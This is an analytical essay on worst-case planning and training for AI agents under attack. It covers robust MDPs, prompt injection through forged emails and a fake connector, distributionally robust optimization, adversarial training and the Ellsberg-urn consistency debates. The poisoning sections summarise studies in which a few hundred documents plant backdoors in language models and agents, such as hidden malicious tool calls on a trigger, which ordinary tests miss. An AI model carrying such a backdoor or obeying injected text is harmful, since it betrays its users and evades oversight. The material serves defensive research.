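Suppose a task takes ten tool calls and fails if an attacker manipulates any of them. The agent's evidence allows up to a 5% probability of manipulation at each call. A rectangular model lets the adversary use the full 5% every time, whatever has happened so far, so the worst-case chance of success is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Now suppose the evidence instead implies that an attacker manipulates one call in the whole run with a probability of at most 5%, and otherwise manipulates none. The chance of success is then at least 95%.

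If a clean run is worth 10 and giving up is worth 0, an agent that uses the 60% figure should give up whenever a manipulated run would lose more than about 15; one that uses the 95% figure should carry on unless the loss would exceed 190. With fifty calls instead of ten, the rectangular figure drops below 8%, while the limit on the whole run still gives 95%. A planner that treats every step separately will therefore refuse long tasks that it would accept if they were split into shorter ones.

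The right model depends on where attacks come from. If the ten calls open ten unrelated web pages, each page's author has a separate chance to plant an injection, and a 60% success rate is a reasonable worst case. If all ten go through one connector that is either malicious or not, then either all ten calls are manipulated or none are. Each call still has a 5% chance of manipulation, but 95% of runs succeed. Iyengar draws a similar distinction between road and data networks. Traffic may well have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, so it makes sense to let the adversary choose the delays again. Data networks run so much faster that an unknown delay may stay the same between visits.

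Some looser sets fall in between. One model that Grand-Clément describes, called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", allows the transition probabilities to depart from the best estimate at most *k* times in a run. If tool calls are normally clean and each departure gives one call a 5% chance of manipulation, the worst-case chance of success over ten calls is 95% for *k* = 1, 90% for *k* = 2 and 77% for *k* = 5. If the planner adds a count of departures so far to each state, it can again work out the worst case one step at a time.

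However, the counter is useful only if the agent can tell when a departure has occurred. Grand-Clément wonders how it could, since an agent normally sees outcomes, not their probabilities. This is a serious problem for prompt injection, because the agent usually does not notice a successful injection. Other relaxations achieve less than they seem to, because several tractable non-rectangular sets give every policy the same worst-case value as their rectangular extensions, at least when rewards do not depend on the next state, as Grand-Clément points out.

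Wiesemann and colleagues also show how to choose the size of the set from data. They use a record of past transitions to compute a confidence region, which contains the true transition probabilities with a chosen probability such as 95%, then find the policy with the best worst case over that region. The policy will do at least as well as its worst-case score with at least that probability. This guarantee holds for an inventory or a machine that wears out, but for an agent's inbox it holds only while attackers behave as they did when the firm collected the record.

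### When the attack changes what the agent sees

In a robust MDP, the agent always knows which state it is in, and the adversary influences only which state the agent's next action leads to. Some attacks fit this description, such as the fake Postmark connector, which made an ordinary call do something extra. Prompt injection instead changes what the agent observes. A forged approval email, for example, does not change whether the manager approved the payment.

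*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Huan Zhang and colleagues, 2020) models this kind of attack as a state-adversarial MDP. This adds to an ordinary MDP a set *B*(*s*) of observations that an adversary may show the agent when the true state is *s*. At each step the adversary sees the true state and picks an observation from the set. The agent chooses its action based only on the observation, while the reward and the next state depend on the action and the true state.

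The approval email example needs two true states, genuine and forged, and in the forged state the adversary can show the agent an email identical to the genuine one. Paying on seeing that email is best if the process starts in the genuine state, where it gains 10, but it loses 190 if the process starts in the forged state, where declining is best. No policy is therefore best from both starting states. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can happen in their model, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best from every state. They also show that a randomised policy can beat every deterministic one. Finding the most damaging adversary for a fixed policy is easier, because the adversary then faces an ordinary MDP.

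The Bellman equation does not apply here because the agent can no longer choose its action separately in each state. It must act the same way wherever it sees the same email, as in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem. Ranking the policies requires a probability for each starting state, which brings back the unknown *q*. The agent could take the worst case over both states, but it would then decline every payment. A robust MDP can hide this difficulty if its designer treats "the manager has approved" as a state that the agent observes.

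Zhang and colleagues also bound the harm an adversary can do. A policy loses little if its action probabilities hardly change between the true state and any observation that could replace it. They trained agents for this stability and tested them on simulated robots and Atari games, in which the adversary could alter each sensor reading or pixel only slightly. Stability is a sensible aim for camera images, where small changes seldom mean anything. But in an email, "approved" and "not approved" differ by one short word, and a useful agent has to react strongly to that difference. Injected text also stays in an agent's context and can influence many later steps, whereas a policy in the basic model responds only to the latest observation.

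### Plans that the agent will not keep

Worst-case planning has another problem, even without an attacker. As information comes in, a maxmin agent may abandon the plan it first considered best. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), a draft of their 2009 critique, Al-Najjar and Weinstein take this as evidence that ambiguity aversion is a mistake and not a rational response to missing information.

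The problem arises even with Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 100. If it isn't, the agent bets on either red or black and receives 100 if correct. Planning to bet on red amounts to Ellsberg's bet III, "red or yellow", and planning to bet on black amounts to bet IV, "black or yellow".

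Before the draw, the agent prefers the plan to bet on black, which is worth 66.7 whatever the mix, to the plan to bet on red, which is worth 33.3 at worst. When it learns that the ball is not yellow, it updates each possible composition of the urn by Bayes' rule. The ball must be red if the urn has no black balls, but is red with a probability of only one third if the urn has sixty. Red is now worth at least 33.3, while black could be worth nothing, so the agent switches to red.

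An agent that foresees the switch knows that hearing the news about yellow will lower the worst-case value of its plan from 66.7 to 33.3. It would therefore pay up to 33.3 to bet on black without hearing the news, even though the news is true, relevant and free. The agent behaves similarly in the price-feed example, where less is at stake. It would abandon its coin toss if it saw the result, so it would pay up to 5 for software that carries out the toss without showing it the result.

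Binding the agent to its plan stops the switching but produces another oddity. Suppose the agent does not start with the yellow prize but can buy it for a fee before the draw. Without the prize, its best plan is to bet on red, worth 33.3. With the prize, its best plan is to bet on black, worth 66.7 minus the fee, so it buys whenever the fee is below 33.3. The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. The fee is spent and the yellow prize can no longer be won, so an agent that bought the prize and one that did not face the same two bets with the same information. Yet the agent that bought it bets on black, while the other bets on red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard this as the error of letting sunk costs affect a decision, which economics teachers work hard to train out of their students.

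A defender would say that the fee has no influence. Before the draw, a bet on black and the yellow prize hedge each other, because one does well in exactly the urns where the other does badly. On this view, the agent that paid is keeping to a plan that made sense as a whole. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that once the agent knows the ball is not yellow, any hedge that involved yellow is irrelevant. The two sides disagree about whether a rational agent should judge its options only by what can still happen.

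### What each reply gives up

In the example, three attractive principles conflict: the common choices at Ellsberg's urn are reasonable, an agent should carry out the plan it judged best, and its later choices should depend only on what it has learned and what it can still obtain. No maxmin agent can satisfy all three in every problem. The economist Marciano Siniscalchi gave his 2009 comment on the critique the title *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*. In another comment that year, Sujoy Mukerji denied that such conflicts make the models unfit for use in economics.

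Epstein and Schneider (2003) avoid the conflict by requiring the set of probability models to be rectangular, the same condition that makes the Bellman equation hold. The set must contain every model that combines one member's probabilities for each piece of news with another member's probabilities for what follows. A maxmin agent that has such a set and updates each model by Bayes' rule never wants to abandon its plan.

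To be consistent in the urn example, the agent must allow for any probability of red between one ninth and 1, although it knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. This range comes from combining probabilities that assume different numbers of black balls. If there are no black balls, the chance of drawing a ball that isn't yellow is one third. If there are sixty, a ball that isn't yellow has a one-third chance of being red. Multiplying the two gives one ninth. The upper limit combines the opposite cases, because with sixty black balls no ball is yellow, and with no black balls every ball that isn't yellow is red. Iyengar, who discusses this example, calls the result "a very counterintuitive prior". The agent now scores the plan to bet on black at 0 and the plan to bet on red at 33.3, so it chooses red at the start and doesn't switch later. It therefore no longer has the preference for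 bet IV that ambiguity aversion was supposed to explain.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should not exclude the kinds of information for which it gives awkward results. Iyengar considers rectangularity often appropriate for tasks of limited length, because the sources of ambiguity at different steps are typically independent. That defence works for the ten unrelated web pages, where the enlarged set contains nothing strange, but not for the single connector, where one hidden fact affects every step, as in the urn example.

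Siniscalchi's approach gives up the second principle. The agent predicts how it will choose later, treats those choices as fixed, and picks the best plan it will actually follow. It never reaches a bad outcome through lack of foresight, but it will still give something up to avoid information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that people sometimes have good reason to restrict their own future choices, for instance when facing an opponent or a craving for cigarettes. They see no such reason here, because the agent would be protecting itself from its own way of reasoning, which it could change.

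The complaint has less force for software, since a designer can choose a whole policy before deployment and bind the agent to it. But doing so may remove most of what was distinctive about ambiguity aversion. Bade (2022) proves in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency* that, for a broad class of preferences, if an agent always carries out its plans and can randomise freely, some expected utility maximiser would make the same choices, as in the coin toss between the price feeds. The uncertainty set still influences the policy, but in the way a well-chosen prior would.

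Bade proposes a compromise in which the agent keeps to its plan when it learns something about the world but not when it learns the result of an independent coin toss. For example, suppose an agent can bet on an event with a known probability of 60%, bet against it, or take a lottery with a 50% chance of a slightly smaller prize. It then receives a signal whose meaning depends on a ball drawn from an urn of unknown composition. Whichever signal arrives, an ordinary ambiguity-averse agent may lose confidence in the 60% and take the lottery, while Bade's agent sticks to its original bet. With the price feeds, though, Bade's agent knows it would not abide by the coin toss, so it settles for the audited feed at 45 and gives up the extra 5.

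Another reply questions whether the agent was ever inconsistent. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, points out that a decision maker plans for the situations she expects, which may differ from those in the theorist's model. Hill's example is an investor with Ellsberg's preferences who is waiting for a drug company's trial results. The usual argument assumes she expects to hear only whether the results are bad. But the company might instead report whether they are good, publish everything or say nothing. If she would prefer one option in some of these cases and another in others, her present preference need not conflict with her plans. Hill shows that if she does expect only the one report, consistency requires her beliefs to be essentially rectangular, so she would not have had Ellsberg's preferences. Hill also argues that such a person refuses information only when accepting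 it would compromise other information she expected to get.

This works better for people than for programs. An investor's expectations are private, so a theorist can easily get them wrong. But an agent's designer often specifies in advance which results each tool can return, so the agent's list of situations may match the theorist's. If it does, Hill's result again implies a rectangular set, which in the urn example means allowing for a probability of red as low as one ninth.

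The remaining option is to keep the plan and let beliefs depend on it. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff suggest that the agent discard whichever models would make it depart from its plan. Once it learns that the ball is not yellow, it has to dismiss every urn with fewer than 15 black balls if it holds the yellow prize, but can keep them all if it does not. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this hard to accept as rational, since the agent learns the same thing about the urn in both cases.

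Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory that reaches the same choices without discarding models, in a series of posts in 2020. They designed it for worlds too complicated for any hypothesis on the agent's list to describe fully, and it combines sets of models with worst-case choice. When new information rules out some outcomes, the agent keeps each model's original probabilities for the outcomes that remain. It also adds to each model's total the expected utility that the ruled-out outcomes would have contributed under that model. Finally, it rescales the results, which does not change how the options rank.

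Let *b* be the share of all the balls that are black, anywhere from 0 to two thirds, and suppose that the agent holds the yellow prize. After it hears that the ball is not yellow, its scores under each model are:

- Bet on black: 100*b* + 100(2/3 − *b*) = 66.7
- Bet on red: 33.3 + 100(2/3 − *b*), which is 33.3 at worst

The second term in each line is the credit for yellow. The agent bets on black, as it planned. Without the yellow prize, the credit is zero. A bet on black is then worth 0 at worst and a bet on red is worth 33.3, so the agent bets on red, again as planned. It has no reason to pay to avoid the news, since the news never makes it depart from its best plan.

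The rule gives up the third principle. To choose between red and black, the agent needs to remember what it would have received if the ball had been yellow, and it still shows the pattern that Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare to a sunk-cost error. This pattern may be embarrassing in a person, but it is easier to defend in a deployed agent, because the credit preserves the worst-case guarantee of 66.7 that the agent had before the draw. An agent that discards the credit and recalculates its worst case after each message can guarantee only 33.3.

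## Worst-case training on poisoned or perturbed data

Maxmin and robust MDPs govern how an agent chooses after somebody has trained it. Developers can also apply worst-case reasoning earlier, when they train the model that will read the emails. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the data, where the loss measures how badly the model does on one example. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead looks for the model θ that solves

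min over θ of { max over *P* in *C* of E[ℓ(θ, *z*) | *P*] }

where ℓ(θ, *z*) is the loss of model θ on example *z*, and the uncertainty set *C* holds distributions close to the observed data. If we read loss as negative utility, this is the maxmin rule. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, describe maxmin theory as its theoretical underpinning. They trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock a newsvendor should buy when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

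The protection that DRO offers depends on what "close to the data" means. Three definitions are common.

### Contamination, divergence and Wasserstein sets

Suppose an attacker supplies a share *e* of the examples and can make them anything at all. The examples then follow the mixture (1 − *e*)*P* + *eQ*, where *P* is the ordinary distribution and *Q* is the attacker's. The expected loss is

(1 − *e*) × (average loss under *P*) + *e* × (average loss under *Q*)

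The attacker controls only *Q*. An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so the most damaging *Q* puts all its weight on the example with the largest loss. The worst case is therefore

(1 − *e*) × average loss + *e* × largest loss

With *e* = 1%, an average loss of 2 and a largest loss of 200, this comes to 1.98 + 2 = 3.98. A second model with an average loss of 2.5 and a largest loss of 50 has a worst case of 2.975. Ordinary training would select the first model, but DRO selects the second whenever *e* is above about 0.33%. In the approval email example, an agent whose best guess for *q* is 0.5% and which allows for 1% contamination behaves as if *q* were about 1.5%. It therefore asks the user, whereas it would have paid if it had relied on its best guess alone.

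A divergence ball contains every distribution whose divergence from the data is below some radius. One common divergence is relative entropy, which also sets the penalty in multiplier preferences. Suppose 1% of the examples have a loss of 200 and the rest have none, so the average is 2. A radius of 0.01 lets the adversary raise the share of high-loss examples to about 2.7% and the average loss to about 5.4.

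This adversary can only reweight examples that are already in the data, because the relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that includes something new. If a firm has no forged approvals on file, this kind of ball doesn't protect it against them, however large the radius. Swapping the two distributions in the formula removes the restriction, and a radius of 0.01 then allows new examples to make up about 1% of the distribution. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give the same event, also allows new examples. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, contaminating a share *r* of the data moves the distribution by at most *r* on this measure.

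A Wasserstein ball requires a way to measure the distance between two examples. If each distribution is a pile of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by how far it travels. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move every example by 0.1, or 1% of the examples by 10. It can create new examples, but the farther they are from the existing ones, the fewer it can create.

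Worst-case training over a Wasserstein ball often amounts to a penalty on sensitivity. Suppose that moving an example by one unit never raises its loss by more than *L*. If the adversary moves a share *m* of the examples over a distance *d*, the average loss rises by at most *L* × *m* × *d*. The budget limits the total of *m* × *d* to the radius *r*, so

worst-case loss ≤ average loss + *r* × *L*

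If the average loss is 2, *L* is 3 and *r* is 0.1, the worst-case loss is at most 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3. Kuhn and colleagues report that this bound is exact for logistic regression and many other linear prediction models. Training these models against the adversary is the same as ordinary training with an added penalty of *r* × *L*. Developers already use such penalties, called regularization, to stop models from fitting noise.

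The version above weights the adversary's changes in proportion to distance and penalizes the steepest slope of the loss. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) links the version that uses squared distances to a penalty on the gradient, which reflects how steep the loss is around the training examples.

A very large radius makes the data irrelevant. Kuhn and colleagues cite a result about investors who know only that the distribution of returns lies within a Wasserstein ball. As the radius grows without limit, their best policy is to divide their money equally among all available assets, whatever the assets' past returns.

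### Adversarial training

Instead of giving the adversary one budget for the whole dataset, a developer can limit how far each example may move. Training then solves

min over θ of the average over examples (*x*, *y*) of { max over changes δ no larger than ε of ℓ(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) }

where *x* is an input such as a photograph and *y* is its correct label. This is adversarial training, which *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) treats as a limiting case of the Wasserstein approach. At each step, the software searches for a small change to each image that raises the loss as much as possible, then adjusts the model to do better on the altered images. The search normally finds a bad change, with no proof that it is the worst one. A standard test limits the change in each pixel to 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%, which people barely notice.

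Adversarial training makes models less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table gives the percentage of unaltered images that the models labelled correctly on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger pictures in a thousand classes).

| Year | CIFAR-10: average adversarially trained model | CIFAR-10: best ordinary model so far | ImageNet: average adversarially trained model | ImageNet: best ordinary model so far |
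|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1 | 93.6 | – | 80.6 |
| 2020 | 84.6 | 99.5 | 60.3 | 90.2 |
| 2022 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 72.6 | 91.0 |
| 2024 | 91.4 | 99.5 | 77.4 | 91.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap widened from 6 points in 2018 to 15 in 2020, mostly because ordinary models improved, then narrowed to 8 by 2024. Some of the gap reflects differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared only models with exactly the same architecture, adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 8 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14 on CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes.

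The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison, from 2024, labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.3% of images under attack. More recent results show the same pattern. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports a model that is right on 94.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 82.6% when the attacker can change pixels by 2/255, and 48.3% at 8/255. The model was designed for a range of attack sizes, so it isn't the strongest at 8/255. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports the effect of training a small network against larger changes than the test allows. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.1% to 77.6%, while accuracy under attack rose only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

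Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose all errors are equally bad and an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong. The most robust CIFAR-10 model then makes fewer errors than the best ordinary one only if more than about 7% of the images come from an attacker. A developer who expects fewer attacks needs another reason to prefer the robust model, such as attackers choosing the images on which an error does the most harm.

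### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that robustness and accuracy can conflict however well a model is trained. In an example similar to theirs, a classifier has to choose between two labels. One feature of the input points to the right label 90% of the time, and attackers can't alter it. Another 10,000 weak features each lean towards the right label by 0.03, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Their sum leans towards the right label by 300, with a standard deviation of only 100, so a classifier that uses the sum is right more than 99% of the time.

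An attacker who can shift every faint feature by 0.06 changes the 300 to −300, and the classifier is then nearly always wrong. To withstand this attack, the classifier must ignore the faint features and accept 90% accuracy. More data or better training wouldn't help, because the faint features are both informative and easy to corrupt.

However, the conflict depends on how much the attacker can change. If the limit is 0.01 per feature, the sum still leans the right way by 200, and the classifier is right about 98% of the time even under attack, so there is no reason to give up the faint features. Tianyu Pang and colleagues also argued in 2022 that accuracy and robustness could be reconciled under a better definition of robustness, since the usual one demands the same answer everywhere near an example, even where the correct answer changes.

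Experiments have not settled the dispute. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a training method with an adjustable safety margin. A small margin barely reduced ordinary accuracy but badly weakened robustness. One of the paper's classifiers nevertheless exceeded 85% accuracy on unaltered images and 50% under attack, beating every method in the comparison on both measures. Earlier methods had therefore lost more accuracy than necessary, though this doesn't show that the loss could reach zero. In Bunzel's comparison of matched architectures, no adversarially trained model beat its ordinary counterpart by more than 0.4 points.

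There is reason to expect further progress on photographs, because people recognise the images with or without the changes. The images must therefore contain the information needed for both kinds of accuracy. Researchers are still looking for ways to use it, for instance in *Robust Alignment* (2026), whose subtitle includes the word "harmonizing" in reference to the two kinds of accuracy. The example with faint features shows that some tasks involve a real conflict between them, but nobody has established how many do.

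### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Adversarial training protects a finished model against altered inputs, but data poisoning changes the model itself. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities, reports that 250 documents can compromise models of very different sizes. The researchers trained 72 models on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, aiming to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger in this study made the model produce gibberish.

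One hundred poisoned documents were not enough for the attack to work, but 250 were, and these made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a model to a task. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

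The study has limits. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a related backdoor, and the researchers didn't test whether backdoors survive the full process that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is a much simpler goal than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than today's frontier models.

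Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) extended the result to agents in *SilentCall*. They ran 161 fine-tuning experiments in which they tried to make an agent add a hidden, malicious tool call to its ordinary ones, and counted the backdoor as installed if the call appeared in at least 90% of conversations containing the trigger. The backdoor was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, but installation became common from about 1,000. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the earlier study, so this is a weaker test of whether clean data dilutes the poison.

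The share of poisoned data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 compromised agents made the malicious call in at most 2% of conversations without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only pretraining, the first stage of training, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, their largest model, at 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts containing one kind of trigger, compared with 13.1% for a model of 0.6 billion parameters. A different kind of trigger succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model, and success fell to 1.4% in a single training run with 2,500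 poisoned documents. A tenth as many documents were enough to make models produce gibberish, so a number that works for one behaviour can be far too small for another.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how an outsider would get documents into pretraining data. They simulated planting comments on web pages and estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would get through web crawling and filtering. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents.

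They also trained models on text that favoured one company over another. In their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the text raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean data. The smallest model kept much more of the effect. In the agents of Hu and colleagues, by contrast, larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor. A general preference may be easier to train away than a response to a trigger that clean training data never contains.

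### Why the number can matter more than the share

Several theoretical papers separate a poisoning attack's success from the damage it does to ordinary accuracy. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) studies one kind of attack, in which poisoned samples teach a classifier to respond to a trigger. It derives that the attack's chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of poisoned samples, while the loss of ordinary accuracy grows with their share of the data. A possible explanation is that clean examples lack the trigger, so adding more of them does little to weaken the model's response to it.

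*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies a model simple enough to solve exactly. If the model's features are fixed in advance, an attacker who cuts the share of poisoned training data by a factor of 100 must make the trigger ten times as strong for it to keep working. If the model learns its own features, as modern networks do, the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger hardly changes in both cases, so a standard test would miss the attack.

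The percentage of poisoned data remains useful for measuring overall damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) use the contamination mixture to study how poison affects a model's performance on clean text. In a smooth model, contaminating a share *e* of the data shifts the learned parameters by an amount proportional to *e*. Since the parameters started at a minimum of the clean loss, where the slope is zero, the loss rises only in proportion to *e*². Doubling the poison should therefore quadruple the damage. In their experiments with small language models, the damage grew as a non-integer power of *e*, which they attribute to rare, extreme examples in the data.

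*FORGE* (2026) reports that the effect of attacks on research agents depends on the proportion of planted documents among those the agents retrieve. A few planted documents have more influence when an agent retrieves few others. Adding trustworthy sources to the retrieved material can therefore dilute an attack in a way that adding clean training data may not.

### What a percentage leaves out

These results show that an uncertainty set defined by a share of the data can understate the threat. In the largest model of the near-constant-number study, 250 documents correspond to *e* = 0.00016%. With an average loss of 2 and a largest loss of 200, the contamination formula gives a worst case of 2.0003. A developer would conclude that the threat is negligible. As the dataset grows, the worst case gets even closer to 2, but the backdoor works just as well.

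The formula holds the model fixed and varies the examples it receives, whereas poisoning changes the model. Peter Huber, the statistician who introduced the contamination model in 1964, wanted to learn about clean data from a contaminated sample. Knowing the percentage of contaminated data helps with that. If 1% of the data is poisoned and losses are never negative, a model with an average loss of 2 on all the data has an average loss of at most 2/0.99, or about 2.02, on the clean data. But an attacker with a backdoor doesn't care about the clean data. Once the agent is in use, the attacker can send it the trigger and cause the largest loss every time.

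Choosing a larger *e* doesn't solve the problem. One percent of the largest training set would be about 1.5 million documents of the length used in the study, some 6,000 times as many as the attack needed. The formula would still describe a fixed model, and training to withstand that much poison would probably make the model much less accurate.

A more relevant guarantee would be that no attacker who plants *k* documents can change what the system does. Suppose a developer splits the data into 501 parts, trains a separate model on each and uses the majority answer. An attacker with 250 documents can corrupt at most 250 models, so if the other 251 agree, their answer still wins the vote. However, each model learns from only about a five-hundredth of the data, which would severely weaken a language model. The developer must also choose *k*, and experiments so far suggest that the number of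 documents an attacker needs depends heavily on the target behaviour and the stage of training.

### Why the guarantees transfer poorly to text

Wasserstein balls and adversarial training both require a way to measure the distance between inputs. For photographs, the size of the change in each pixel works reasonably well, but no agreed measure captures which emails an attacker could write.

Counting altered words treats two emails as close when they differ only by a "not" that reverses the meaning, and as distant when one is a complete rewrite of the other with the same meaning. A developer could instead measure distance by meaning. But a good forgery has the same content as a genuine approval, so the two are close even though the agent should pay only on the genuine one. Training the agent to respond alike to all nearby emails would then teach it to pay on forgeries. The correct response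 depends on who sent the email, which neither distance measures.

The other two sets don't need a distance but have different problems. A relative-entropy ball covers only emails already on file, but attackers write new ones. A contamination set covers every email anyone could write, which is too many to be useful. Any model that sometimes pays would probably pay in response to some forged email. If so, all such models have the same largest loss, and the contamination formula ranks them by average loss, as ordinary training does. Only a model that never pays has a smaller largest loss.

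Poisoning studies also suggest that malicious text need not look unusual. In simulations by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the data filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments. The poisoned documents that Hu and colleagues used read like ordinary technical prose, so a filter has little to detect.

A developer may do better to define the uncertainty set by what the attacker controls. An outsider can write an email in any wording but can't produce a valid cryptographic signature, so the set would include every possible wording of an unsigned approval and exclude forged approvals with a valid signature. The developer would not need to measure how far apart two emails are.

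## The case for modelling the attacker

An uncertainty set based on what attackers can write includes every email they could send, but attackers choose which ones to send. Most want something, usually money, and every attempt involves some time, money or risk. The main alternative to worst-case planning uses this information. The agent works out what an attacker would gain from each attack, assigns ordinary probabilities to what the attacker will do, and maximises expected utility.

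### Odds that somebody can change

Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who object that ambiguity-averse agents abandon their own plans, also explain why caution about unknown odds seems sensible. Outside the laboratory, whoever offers a bet has often chosen it because they know something the other person doesn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein write of gambles in general that "the fact that they are offered tends to be bad news". A car dealer knows more about the car than the buyer does, and a stranger who wants to bet on a horse may have heard something about it. People who learn to avoid such offers do well, but they then make the mistake of applying the habit to Ellsberg's urn, where nobody can change the odds.

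Suppose a firm's agent has to decide whether to send a lorry by a route that a storm might close, and whether to make a payment approved by email. In both cases, its evidence puts the probability of trouble between 0.1% and 10%. A maxmin agent plans for 10% both times. On Al-Najjar and Weinstein's view, the agent should use its best estimate for the storm, because the weather doesn't depend on where the lorry goes. But somebody may have sent the email precisely because the agent tends to pay. An agent with a fixed preference for caution treats the two cases alike, while one that uses game theory can distinguish them by considering who can change the odds and what they would gain.

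Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who suggests that investors are too cautious when the other side knows as little as they do and not cautious enough when it knows more. They also cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which 96% of the subjects who could correctly combine the probabilities in a two-stage gamble were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who couldn't were averse to it. Aydogan and colleagues' study of actuaries found a much weaker link between this ability and attitudes to ambiguity, so the evidence that ambiguity aversion is simply an error is mixed.

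Defenders of ambiguity aversion have several answers. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, treats attitudes to ambiguity as a matter of taste, like attitudes to risk, and sees nothing irrational in a taste that people still endorse after reflection. Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, considers Ellsberg's examples a poor guide to why ambiguity-averse preferences are appealing. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the critics that existing theories fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational, but argues that a rational person facing ambiguity should aim for robustness instead of avoiding ambiguity.

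Siniscalchi's answer is less helpful for an AI agent, because its tastes come from its designer. The designer could reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein by using a narrow uncertainty set for storms and a wider one for emails. But to decide how much wider, the designer would need to consider who sends forgeries and why, which is a step towards modelling the attacker.

### Urns filled by allies and opponents

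*Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games* (Dominiak and Duersch, 2015) tested whether people care who sets the odds. In a Heidelberg laboratory, 104 participants made Ellsberg's two choices, with a prize of 4 euros for each winning bet. Each urn held 10 red balls and 20 that were black or yellow in an unknown mix. In one group, another participant chose the mix and earned the same amount as the bettor. In a second group, that participant instead received 12 euros minus the bettor's winnings. In the third group, the experimenter filled the urn, as in most earlier studies.

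| Who filled the urn | Deciders who bet on the known odds both times |
|---|---|
| An ally | 7 of 31 (22.6%) |
| An opponent | 16 of 33 (48.5%) |
| The experimenter | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |

The ally's group differed significantly from each of the others, while the opponent's and experimenter's groups did not differ significantly from each other. All the deciders had the same information about the balls, so a maxmin rule with a fixed uncertainty set predicts no difference between the groups.

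Game theory predicts that people will bet differently with an ally than against an opponent. A decider who takes the known odds both times wins one bet on average, whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. A decider who favours yellow, by betting on red over black and then on "red or yellow", wins between two thirds of a bet and one and a third on average, depending on the number of yellow balls. An opponent who expects this will put in no yellow balls, while an ally will put in twenty. With an ally, it makes sense to pick a colour and hope that the ally picks the same one. Most deciders with allies did pick a colour, but their allies often picked the other one, and these deciders earned slightly less on average than they would have by choosing at random.

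The results fit game theory only loosely. Among deciders facing an opponent, 45.5% still favoured one colour, which left them open to exploitation. Dominiak and Duersch suspect that some of them ignored the other player. Betting on the unknown odds both times also wins one bet on average, whatever the mix of colours, yet few people did it. A maxmin theorist could also say that the decider's uncertainty set depends on who filled the urn. Dominiak and Duersch reply that a theory has no predictive power if its parameters can change with every situation.

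They also disagree with Al-Najjar and Weinstein about why people are cautious in ordinary urn experiments. They think participants may reasonably see the experimenter as an opponent, since the experimenter both fills the urn and pays the winnings, so their caution need not be a misapplied habit. If so, many earlier experiments recorded sensible play against a suspected opponent, and are weaker evidence that people dislike ambiguity in general.

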